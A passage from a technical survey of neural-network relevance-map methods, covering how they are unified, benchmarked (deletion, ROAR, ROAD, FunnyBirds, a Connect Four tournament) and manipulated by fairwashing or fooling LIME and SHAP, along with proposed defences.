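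In an experiment with a three-layer network trained on the life-expectancy data, the methods formed two clusters with similar scores within each. One cluster was the gradient and SmoothGrad, and the other was LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. The methods in the second cluster come from different families, but they all return a weight multiplied by a value, at least on a linear model. The clusters may therefore reflect this multiplication more than the choice of neighbourhood.

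### Sharing out interactions

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) covers more of the backpropagation family. It expands the network in a Taylor series around the reference input. A term with only one feature is that feature's independent effect, and a term with several features is an interaction between them. Each of the fourteen methods is a rule for dividing these terms among the features.

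A product of two features consists of a single interaction. The table shows the scores of x1 and x2 for two such functions at (2, 3), with reference (0, 0).

| Method | x1·x2 (output 6) | x1²·x2 (output 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6, 6 | 24, 12 |
| Occlusion | 6, 6 | 12, 12 |
| Shapley values | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3 | 8, 4 |

Occlusion gives the whole interaction to each feature, because removing either one makes the product 0. Shapley values split it equally, and integrated gradients splits it in proportion to the exponents. According to Deng and colleagues, gradient times input uses only a first-order term. They take its derivative at the input, although they expand the other terms around the reference. At the reference, both derivatives of x1·x2 are 0, so the scores would be 0 instead of 6.

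A ReLU network has no Taylor series at its kinks, but Deng and colleagues prove that the total interaction between features can also be found by masking. For two features, it is

v(both) − v(x1 only) − v(x2 only) + v(neither)

With reference value 0, the interaction between the two features is 1 for the AND network and −1 for the OR network. Each feature's independent effect is 0 in the AND network and 1 in the OR network. Occlusion adds the whole interaction to the independent effect, which gives 1 for AND and 0 for OR. Shapley values add half of it, which gives 0.5 for both networks. Reporting the independent effects and the interaction separately would distinguish the networks.

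Deng and colleagues prefer methods that divide every term completely, and only among the features it contains. Shapley values, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP do this. Occlusion doesn't, because it counts interactions more than once, but it is meant to measure what would be lost without a feature, not to divide up the output.

The results for DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP apply to one layer at a time and may not hold for a whole network. Deng and colleagues checked their formulas numerically for seven of the methods, on polynomials and a small sigmoid network, and found errors below 3%. They placed the reference close to the input, where a short Taylor series works best, so the check doesn't show how well one would work with a distant reference such as a black image.

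Taimeskhanov and Garreau build scores from those of simple functions instead of comparing existing methods. They choose scores for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then approximate the network by a sum of such functions and add up their scores. In one version with two features between 0 and 1, the score of x1 is the network's average output when x1 is fixed and x2 varies evenly over its range. At the input (1, 1), each feature gets 1 in the OR network and 0.5 in the AND network.

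These scores distinguish the two networks, but they don't satisfy completeness and can be nonzero for unused features, as when x2 gets 0.5 for y = x1. The framework recovers a few methods that average over missing features, but it requires that two models with nearly equal outputs everywhere get nearly equal scores. Gradient maps don't meet this condition, because a tiny, rapid ripple in the output can have a steep slope.

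### All the scores on the two networks

The table starts with methods that stay close to the input (1, 1) or use only the activations there, and ends with methods that go as far as the reference. A missing feature is set to 0 unless the table gives another value.

| Method | Family | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | local linearisation | 0 | 1 |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation, basic LRP | backpropagation | 0 | 1 |
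| LRP, γ = 1 | backpropagation | 0 | 0.67 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | backpropagation | 0 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME, σ = 0.5 | local linearisation | 0.079 | 0.921 |
| Occlusion | partial input | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion, missing feature 0.5 or a random bit | partial input | 0 | 0.5 |
| LIME, h = 0.5 | local linearisation | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| LIME, h = 1 | local linearisation | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| LIME, h = 2 | local linearisation | 0.438 | 0.562 |
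| LIME, equal weights | local linearisation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RDE, random bits, λ = 0.1 | partial input | any split of 0.6 | 0.87 |
| Shapley values, missing feature 0.5 | partial input | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, random bits | partial input | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | partial input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP | backpropagation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | not placed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

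The scores depend more on the reference than on the family. Gradient maps, basic LRP and occlusion come from different families but all give 0 and 1. Shapley values, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients compare the input with (0, 0) and all give 0.5. LIME moves from the first group to the second as its kernel widens.

The methods that agree on 0.5 do so partly because any complete method that treats the two features alike must give this score. The methods group differently for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), where the features have different values. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input all give (1, 0), while the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) and the occlusion scores are (1, 1).

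## Which methods find the features that the network relies on?

Randomising a network's weights can expose a method that ignores them, but it can't show that a method picks out the right features. A map is faithful if its scores match what the network relies on. The right scores are usually unknown, so in practice researchers call a map faithful if it does well on a particular test. Most of these tests change the highest-scoring features and measure the effect on the output.

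### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the features of an input one after another, starting with the most relevant, and records the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the map. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the features in the same order, so the output rises quickly if the map is good.

Deletion favours maps that rank indispensable features first, and insertion favours maps that first rank features sufficient on their own. Suppose an input contains x1, x2 and x3, and the output is 0.6 if x1 or x2 is present, plus 0.4 if x3 is present. Deleting x3 first lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, while deleting x1 or x2 first leaves it at 1, so deletion favours a map that ranks x3 first. Insertion favours one that starts with x1 or x2, because adding either to an empty input raises the output to 0.6, compared with 0.4 for x3.

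| Order of relevance | Output after each insertion | Output after each deletion |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.6, 1, 1 | 1, 0.6, 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 1, 0.4, 0 |

If we add up the outputs in each cell, the best order for insertion is the worst for deletion. Occlusion scores the features 0, 0 and 0.4, and their Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so both methods rank x3 first and do well at deletion. A search for the single feature that best preserves the output picks x1 or x2, either of which is a better start for insertion.

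Macdonald and colleagues used an insertion test to compare Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE) with gradient maps, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP, guided backpropagation, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition. They started from a random image, put back the original pixels in order of relevance, and measured the distortion at each step. They averaged the results over several random images.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the distortion fell fastest for RDE. For a picture of a six, RDE marked an area at the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. On STL-10, a set of small colour photographs, RDE again did best with only a few pixels in place, but not always with more. Macdonald and colleagues had expected this, because RDE highlights only a few pixels and isn't designed to rank the rest.

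RDE had an advantage in this comparison, since it minimises nearly the same distortion that the test measures. The result shows that the search works, but it is weaker evidence that the network relies on the chosen pixels when given the whole photograph.

### A bird's head that isn't in the picture

Later masks gave concrete grounds for this doubt. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to improve on RDE's results, and Wäldchen and colleagues examined the masks it produced for a photograph of a bird. The masks from all four versions of the optimiser showed an extra bird's head where the photograph has none. The photograph's gradient map did not show this head.

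The optimiser can do this because the random pixels don't depend on the pixels it keeps. If it keeps a head-shaped patch of plain black background, the patch stands out against the coloured noise, and the network responds to the outline. Wäldchen and colleagues call such a mask a "superstimulus" and compare the mechanism to adversarial examples, inputs altered to mislead a network. The mask does very well in the insertion test because it keeps the class score high with few pixels, but the outline that produces this score exists only in the test image.

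Realistic filling would prevent this. A good generative model, given a patch of black background, would probably fill the surroundings with black too, and the head would disappear. But the true distribution of photographs is unknown, and a method that optimises its masks against a particular kind of filling can exploit that filling's errors.

Recent work still relies on deletion and insertion. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains a model to rank the regions of a photograph, uses both on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also reports several other tests, including a comparison with the outlines of objects, to check that its good results are not only due to what the model was trained to optimise.

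### The replacement value

Even for maps that nobody has optimised, the results depend on what replaces a removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that this choice strongly affects how methods rank in deletion and insertion tests.

The two investments show how a ranking can reverse. The capital is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, for a total of $115,000. Gradient times input ranks the first investment higher, while the plain gradient ranks the second higher. If removing an investment means setting it to zero, removing the first leaves $10,000 and removing the second leaves $105,000, so gradient times input does better on the deletion test.

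Now suppose that we remove an investment by replacing it with the average investor's amount, which is $120,000 for the first investment and $500 for the second. Removing the first raises the capital to $136,000, while removing the second lowers it to $110,000. The plain gradient now scores better, although the function and the two maps are the same as before.

A method that uses the same reference input as the test therefore has an advantage. Choosing a neutral replacement value may not solve this, because a network that has never seen images with missing pixels may react to any replacement. This problem led to tests that retrain the network.

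### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly a network reacts to the removal itself. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

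Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), takes this into account:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Hooker and colleagues used shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average the results.
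4. Compare the accuracy with that for random scores and for an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. The better the map, the lower the accuracy.

They first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, so that the 12 useless ones were removed first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until all 12 were gone.

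One test on photographs compared 18 versions of the methods on three datasets: ImageNet, pictures of food and pictures of birds. Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random scores. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 maps, did worse than a single map.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants of SmoothGrad, did far better than random on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from each noisy copy before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores across the copies. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so VarGrad equals SmoothGrad-Squared minus the square of SmoothGrad.

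In the two small networks, with σ = 0.5, SmoothGrad-Squared applied to gradients gives the same scores as SmoothGrad (0.079 for OR and 0.921 for AND) because each derivative is 0 or 1. VarGrad gives 0.072 for both. It measures how much the derivative varies near the input, so it can't distinguish a feature whose derivative is nearly always 1 from one whose derivative is nearly always 0. VarGrad still did well in ROAR, which is a reason to question what ROAR measures.

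### What retraining confounds

The maps explain the original network, not the new one. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, either of them reveals the label, and the original network uses only the first. A correct map ranks the first pixel highest. When that pixel is removed, the new network learns to use the second, and accuracy doesn't fall. A map that gives both pixels high scores does better in the test but describes the original network less well. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed, and they test several levels of removal to find the point where it does.

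ROAR therefore measures how much information a map's top features contain about the label. Similarly, Shapley values with the conditional average may reflect the data more than the network.

Nearby pixels in a photograph are often almost redundant in this way, which favours smooth maps. If the removed pixels are scattered, the new network can use their neighbours instead, but not if whole patches are gone. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, a method that learns masks, did best, slightly ahead of the paper's own method. The paper attributed their lead to their smooth maps, and its own method did about as well when its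 maps were smoothed.

Smoothness can't explain all the results, because ordinary SmoothGrad also averages many maps and did badly on Hooker and colleagues' datasets. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that the benchmark has a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

The shape of the covered area can also reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so the test covers it with a plain colour. The new network can then get the answer from the position of the plain patch, so accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

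They express this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the image after filling, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side determines how accurate the new network can be. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining pixels. In the example, this is 0 bits, since the object is gone. The mask itself contains 1 bit, because it is on either the left or the right. If the filling is a plain colour, the image reveals the mask, so the last term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling blends in with the background so well that the image no longer reveals the mask, the last term is 1 bit, so the total is 0 and the new network can do no better than chance.

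The ROAD test (RemOve And Debias) replaces removed pixels with values calculated from neighbouring pixels plus some noise, which makes it harder to detect which pixels were removed. Earlier tests often ranked methods differently depending on whether they removed the most or the least relevant pixels first. With ROAD's replacement values, the two rankings agreed much better. Retraining also made little difference to the results, so ROAD omits it, which cuts computation by up to 99%.

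Leaving out retraining also means that ROAD tests the original network. But the network again has to classify images unlike those it was trained on, though they differ less than images with patches of plain colour do. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well.

### Birds with removable parts

Researchers who design the data themselves can remove features without creating off-manifold inputs. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. Half of the training images had parts removed at random, so a bird without a beak was within the training distribution.

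Hesse and colleagues add up the relevance scores within each part and test three things:

- Finding the important parts. The highlighted parts should be enough to identify the species, and removing them should change the decision. Parts and background objects that barely affect the output should not be highlighted.
- Ranking the parts. They remove one part at a time and compare the drop in the output with the part's relevance. The result is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation, so 0.5 means no relation.
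- Telling classes apart. They pick two other species that each share two different parts with the bird. The map for each of these species should favour the parts that it shares.

The table gives results for VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, in that order. RISE runs the network on many randomly masked images and scores each pixel by the average output for the masks that keep it. The LRP version is one that Chefer and colleagues adapted to transformers.

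| Method | Family | Finding parts | Ranking parts | Telling classes apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | local linearisation | 0.84, 0.58, 0.54 | 0.55, 0.54, 0.51 | 0.69, 0.80, 0.67 |
| LIME | local linearisation | 0.91, 0.86, 0.90 | – | – |
| RISE | partial input | 0.79, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.73, 0.56, 0.79 | 0.83, 0.61, 0.75 |
| LRP for transformers | backpropagation | –, –, 0.90 | –, –, 0.74 | –, –, 0.95 |
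| Integrated gradients | not placed | 0.95, 0.86, 0.88 | 0.67, 0.59, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.98, 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | not placed | 0.91, 0.74, 0.81 | 0.75, 0.55, 0.70 | 0.93, 0.78, 0.48 |

Integrated gradients had the best average among the methods that work on all three networks. On the transformer, LRP did better overall than integrated gradients, at 0.86 against 0.82. Gradient times input was the weakest method in the table on the transformer, where its ranking of the parts was almost unrelated to the measured drops.

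The methods with both scores did better at finding the important parts than at ranking them, except for RISE on the transformer. For gradient times input, the difference was small on two of the networks. Even RISE's ranking score of 0.79 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues suggest that one number per feature may be too simple to describe what the network does.

LIME's low overall score in the paper, about 0.3, is misleading because Hesse and colleagues used LIME only to mark pixels as important or unimportant and counted its missing results in the other two tests as zeros. LIME's regression also produces graded coefficients, which they didn't test.

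The known answers also depend on how importance is defined. The drop after removing one part is that part's occlusion score, so the ranking test favours methods that agree with occlusion. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing only one may change little, as in the OR network, and a map that gives both parts high scores does worse on the test. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats the parts as if the network processed each one separately.

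Games are another source of known answers, because the rules often determine which pieces matter. *Check Mate* (2022) provides 30 million chess positions with explanations it describes as "near ground-truth".

### Training a network to play Connect Four with missing information

Wäldchen and colleagues used Connect Four, in which two players drop pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to get four in a line. Their network receives the board as three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the red pieces, the blue pieces and the free fields. To hide a piece's colour, they set its entry in the red and blue grids to zero. The third grid still shows that the field is occupied, so the network can always choose a legal move.

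The network learned by playing against itself, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its policy output gives a probability for each of the seven columns. During training, a random share of the colours was missing on every turn. Wäldchen and colleagues trained three agents with different limits on this share and tested them against a program that chooses moves by simulating many games. They also counted how many of the 41 moves in a perfectly played game each agent predicted.

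| Agent | Colours hidden in training | Win rate against 500 simulations | Win rate against 2,000 simulations | Perfect moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FI | none | 97.2% | 91.0% | 39 |
| PI-50 | up to half | 79.3% | 49.7% | 39 |
| PI-100 | up to all | 68.4% | 32.8% | 29 |

The researchers chose PI-50 to compare the relevance methods. It is weaker than the agent trained with full information, but they could not beat it. It wins less often when more colours are missing, so a method that reveals the right pieces should help it win.

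This setup avoids the main problems of the tests on photographs. The network has learned what a missing colour means, so the test needs no replacement value or retraining. There is also no random noise, so a mask can't create a false feature by contrasting with it.

### The tournament

In the tournament, both sides use PI-50, but a different relevance method decides what each one sees. On every turn:

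1. The relevance method sees the whole board and explains the move that PI-50 considers most likely to be right.
2. For each piece, the absolute scores of its red and blue entries are added together.
3. PI-50 sees the colours of the half of the pieces with the highest totals.
4. It draws a move at random according to its new probabilities.

The table uses the win rates that Wäldchen and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2022. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, and a draw counted as half a win. The first column of results averages each method's win rates against the other six. The Frank-Wolfe method searches for a limited number of colours that preserve the probability of the chosen move, as RDE does for pixels.

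| Method | Family | Against the other methods | Against random scores | Against the full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | backpropagation | 59.6% | 86.1% | 25.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe | partial input | 58.7% | 84.8% | 29.4% |
| DeepSHAP | backpropagation | 58.1% | 87.1% | 26.3% |
| Gradient | local linearisation | 49.4% | 81.9% | 21.7% |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | backpropagation | 49.0% | 80.5% | 22.6% |
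| LRP, epsilon rule | backpropagation | 46.8% | 81.0% | 16.7% |
| SmoothGrad | local linearisation | 28.5% | 67.6% | 11.3% |

The first three methods are practically tied, with win rates between 49.6% and 50.4% in their games against each other. The gradient, Deep Taylor Decomposition and LRP form a second group. SmoothGrad is far behind, but even it beat random scores about two-thirds of the time. A second comparison, in which each method selected the input for PI-50 in games against an opponent with full information, confirmed these groups.

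Some methods in the backpropagation family rank at the top and others in the middle. The similar results for LRP and the gradient are less surprising, because LRP with a small ε is nearly the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network. On a board of zeros and ones, multiplying by the input only removes the scores for the colour that a piece doesn't have.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad did badly because its noise produces boards that never occur in the game, such as one with a field that is 0.8 red and −0.1 blue. The Frank-Wolfe method had an advantage because it optimises for the agent's choice of move, which makes the equally good results of DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation more impressive.

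### Five hundred winning moves

A high win rate shows that the revealed pieces were useful, but not that they led to the original decision. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore collected 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% confident in a move that wins the game. The winning move completes a line with three existing pieces, so these three should be the reason the agent chose it. The test counts how many of a method's three highest-scoring pieces belong to the line, or to one of the lines if the move completes several.

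DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation, LRP and the gradient all did much better at this than sampled Shapley values, while the Frank-Wolfe method did worse. When limited to a few pieces, the Frank-Wolfe method often found either all three or none, and the pieces it chose sometimes supported the right move for a different reason, such as another threat on the board. The method also uses partly revealed colours, which are off-manifold for this agent. Rounding its scores to a definite set of pieces sometimes changed the agent's move.

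The weak result for Shapley values is surprising, since the agents could evaluate partial inputs directly. PI-50 was not trained on boards with more than half the colours missing, so Wäldchen and colleagues also computed partial Shapley values, which use only the orders in which at least half of the pieces come before the piece being scored. These values keep the symmetry, linearity and null-player properties, but do not add up to the change in the output. The partial values identified two or three of the right pieces in at least 75% of positions. Including the other orders made the results worse, even for PI-100, which was trained on boards with any number of colours missing.

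Wäldchen and colleagues trace this to the training objective. When very few colours are visible, there is often no clear best move, and the training did not push the agent strongly enough towards equal probabilities for all columns. PI-100's moves were essentially random in many such positions. Shapley values give these positions as much weight as nearly complete ones, so the average includes a lot of noise.

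The way Shapley values average may also have contributed. If the agent recognises a win only when it sees all three pieces, a piece makes a difference only if it is added after the other two. This happens in a third of all orders, but in about 58% of the orders that partial Shapley values use on a large board. The gradient at the full board doesn't have this problem, because all three pieces are visible.

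To fix this, Wäldchen and colleagues propose training the agent to estimate its chance of winning instead of choosing a move. It could still do this sensibly with no colours visible, when a reasonable estimate might be 50%. Similarly, a classifier could be allowed to answer "I don't know". They did not test either idea. The experiment therefore shows that training on partial inputs isn't enough to make Shapley values reliable, but leaves open whether they would do better with a better-trained agent.

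The experiment covers one game and one network design. Wäldchen and colleagues expect this setup to be hard to extend to tasks with many redundant features, such as classifying photographs, where a network can often predict hidden pixels from their neighbours.

### Why the rankings differ

Guided backpropagation was among the winners in Connect Four and did well when Binder and colleagues blurred the most relevant patches of photographs, but it was no better than random in ROAR. Integrated gradients was no better than random in ROAR either, yet it did best overall on the artificial birds. Biases in the tests explain some of these differences, but even fair tests can disagree because they measure different things.

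*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that common measures of faithfulness rank the same pair of explanations differently. The OR network gives a simple example. Compare the gradient map, (0, 0), with the Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5), by how well they predict the drop in the output when features are set to 0:

| Features removed | Actual drop | Predicted by (0, 0) | Predicted by (0.5, 0.5) |
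|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient map scores better on a test that removes one feature at a time, and the Shapley values score better on a test that removes both features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also lists completeness as a measure. Methods that are complete by construction always pass, including a useless one that assigns the whole output to the first pixel.

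The tests also use different information from a relevance map. Deletion, insertion and ROAR use only the order of the features, and the Connect Four tournament uses only which half of the pieces scores higher. None of these four tests measures whether a feature with twice the score matters twice as much. FunnyBirds adds up the scores within each part, which helps methods whose maps are noisy from pixel to pixel but correct on average.

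The results also depend on how negative scores are treated. When Hesse and colleagues took the absolute values of integrated gradients, the method got slightly better at finding the important parts, but its score for telling classes apart fell from 0.92 to 0.84 on VGG16 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. The Connect Four tournament also used absolute values and did not measure whether a map shows that a piece counts against a move, so a method like guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals, is at little disadvantage there.

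Finally, the results depend on the network. In the FunnyBirds tests on VGG16, RISE averaged 0.78 and gradient times input averaged 0.69. This clear lead disappeared on ResNet-50, trained on the same pictures, where RISE averaged 0.62 and gradient times input 0.64. The small gap on ResNet-50 could be due to chance, since the averages differed by up to 0.039 when Hesse and colleagues trained the same network twice.

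## How much does a relevance map tell us about the network's behaviour?

People usually study a relevance map to find out how a network behaves, but the map can be misleading. Networks that give the same outputs on all real data can have different maps, and networks with the same relevance scores can respond quite differently when the input changes.

### Inputs that training doesn't cover

All three families depend on how the network responds to off-manifold inputs, as Wäldchen and colleagues argue.

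In local linearisation, LIME samples inputs unlike real data, and a gradient covers changes in every direction, including those in which real data never vary. Ordinary training optimises the network's outputs without constraining the gradient with respect to the input, so this gradient need not reflect the decision. Wäldchen and colleagues think that it often does, because training by gradient descent indirectly favours informative gradients. This no longer holds once someone has tampered with the trained network.

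Among partial-input methods, Shapley values, Anchors and Rate-Distortion Explanation all have this weakness unless the characteristic function fills in missing features realistically. In backpropagation methods, it comes from the baseline values in each layer, which may not correspond to any real input.

If the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the networks y = x1, y = x2, OR and AND agree on all the data, but their gradient maps at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) respectively. Someone who wants a particular map can therefore get it by changing how a network behaves elsewhere, while keeping its outputs on real data the same.

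### A loan model with a harmless map

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, for any classifier and almost any target map, there is another classifier with identical outputs on the data manifold and a gradient map close to the target. If the inputs have D features, real data vary in only d directions, and the relevance scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference between the two maps is at most d/D. With 3,000 features and 30 directions, this bound is 0.01. The theorem also covers gradient times input and LRP with the epsilon rule.

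Their simplest example is a bank that discriminates against women. Its model computes a score from gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income:

score = 0.9·gender + 0.1·income

The gradient map, (0.9, 0.1), exposes the discrimination. Now the bank adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. If everyone pays 40% of their income, then 0.4·income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it without changing a single decision:

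score = 0.9·gender + 0.1·income + 1000·(0.4·income − taxes)

The derivatives are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes. For an applicant with an income of 1 in the model's units, gradient times input assigns a relevance of 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes, which makes gender look negligible.

The example is crude, and an auditor might notice two huge scores that nearly cancel. For image classifiers, Anders and colleagues trained a second network to give the same outputs as the first but produce relevance maps in the shape of the number 42. On test images, the maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the "42", while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. One manipulated network produced the false map for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The attack also worked on LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 in the hidden layers.

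### Changing the picture instead

An attacker who can't replace the network may still be able to alter the input. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs that gave them entirely different maps but left the network's outputs almost the same. One picture of a dog got the map of a cat. Wäldchen and colleagues list this work among demonstrations that replace the network, but it changes only the input.

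The attack starts from the original picture and uses gradient descent to reduce two quantities, the difference between the current map and the target map, and the change in the network's outputs. ReLUs cause a difficulty because their slope is constant except at the kink, so the gradient map gives the search no direction to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus during the search:

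softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(β·z)) / β

They ran the attack on 100 pictures for each of six methods, including LRP, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, and then tested the altered pictures on the original ReLU network. The classification never changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001.

Their explanation is geometric. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a tiny step along it can greatly change the gradient's direction without changing the output. They proved that this direction changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. Smilkov and colleagues had already seen gradients jump under random noise. The attack shows that someone can also steer these jumps towards a chosen map.

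### Hiding race from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP only see a network's outputs, but they ask for outputs on artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that recognise such inputs and treat them differently:

1. Take real records and make altered copies of them, as LIME or SHAP would.
2. Train a detector to tell the real records from the copies. Slack and colleagues used a random forest.
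3. Apply a discriminatory rule to records that look real and a harmless rule to those that look altered.

The discriminatory rule used only race on the criminal defendant records and the US community crime data, and only gender on the German credit applications. The harmless rule used one other feature instead. The table shows how often the attack moved the top relevance score away from race or gender on records the attacker had not used. The last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP still followed the discriminatory rule.

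| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Discriminatory rule kept (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME followed the discriminatory rule on every real record. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the coefficient for a made-up, irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42. Slack and colleagues turned off LIME's usual sorting of values into bins, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack works with binning on.

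SHAP was harder to fool. When the harmless rule combined two features, the attack displaced race in only 67% of the defendants' records and 71% of the community records. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which tends to spread the total over several features when no single one stands out. A classifier built to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, so it helps an auditor to use a method the attacker didn't expect.

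### Defences

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data manifold. In the loan example, this means removing the component in the direction of 0.4·income − taxes, since no applicant can move in that direction. The original and manipulated models then get the same scores: 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. On images, the projected maps were less noisy and remained much harder to manipulate, even when the attacker trained against the projection.

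The manifold is difficult to find. For simple pictures of digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through the nearest training examples. The small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 were too sparse for this, so they trained another network to learn the manifold's shape, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They say the task takes a lot of computation and is challenging for large photographs.

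Dombrowski and colleagues recommend smoothing as a defence against altered pictures. They compute the map with softplus units in place of the ReLUs and leave the classifier unchanged. A small softplus parameter β limits the curvature, and values around 1 worked well in their tests. They proved that, for a single ReLU, this substitution is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a certain noise distribution and infinitely many samples, but it needs only one backward pass. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful.

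However, a smoothed map describes a smoothed network. With β = 1, the gradient scores at (1, 1) become 0.269 for OR and 0.731 for AND instead of 0 and 1. Smoothing also does nothing for the loan model, whose score is linear and has no curvature to reduce. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents ways to reduce curvature during training, such as penalising large weights. This makes maps more stable when the input changes slightly, but whoever trains the network has to cooperate.

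For Shapley values, the corresponding defence is to fill in missing features with the conditional average. Frye and colleagues point out that if the other features determine a person's gender, a developer can replace gender in the model's formula with an expression in those features. The new model makes the same decisions without using the gender entry. Filling in missing features with the conditional average still gives both models the same scores.

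These scores can be hard to estimate, and they depend on correlations in the data. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics argue in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) that training the surrogate network that Frye and colleagues use is even harder than training the original model. Their alternative, ManifoldShap, fills in missing values without regard to the known ones, as the random-example rule does, but discards completed inputs that fall outside a region of realistic data.

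A network computes y = x1, and we want to explain its output at (1, 1). The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 45% of the data, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 5%. The conditional average gives x1 a score of 0.3 and x2 a score of 0.2, even though the network ignores x2. ManifoldShap's scores depend on the region the user chooses. They are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2 if the region includes all four inputs, and 0.25 for each if it excludes the two rare ones.

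No method can avoid this trade-off completely. When the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), a method that is immune to manipulation has to give y = x1 and y = x2 the same map. It then can't score the unused feature zero in both networks unless it scores both features zero. In the loan example, the projected gradient likewise gives taxes a score of 0.034, although the original model didn't use them.

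Training a network on partial inputs, as Wäldchen and colleagues did for Connect Four, is also a defence against hidden biases. Partial inputs are then part of the network's normal task, so hiding a bias would require changing its behaviour on them, and a performance test could detect that change.

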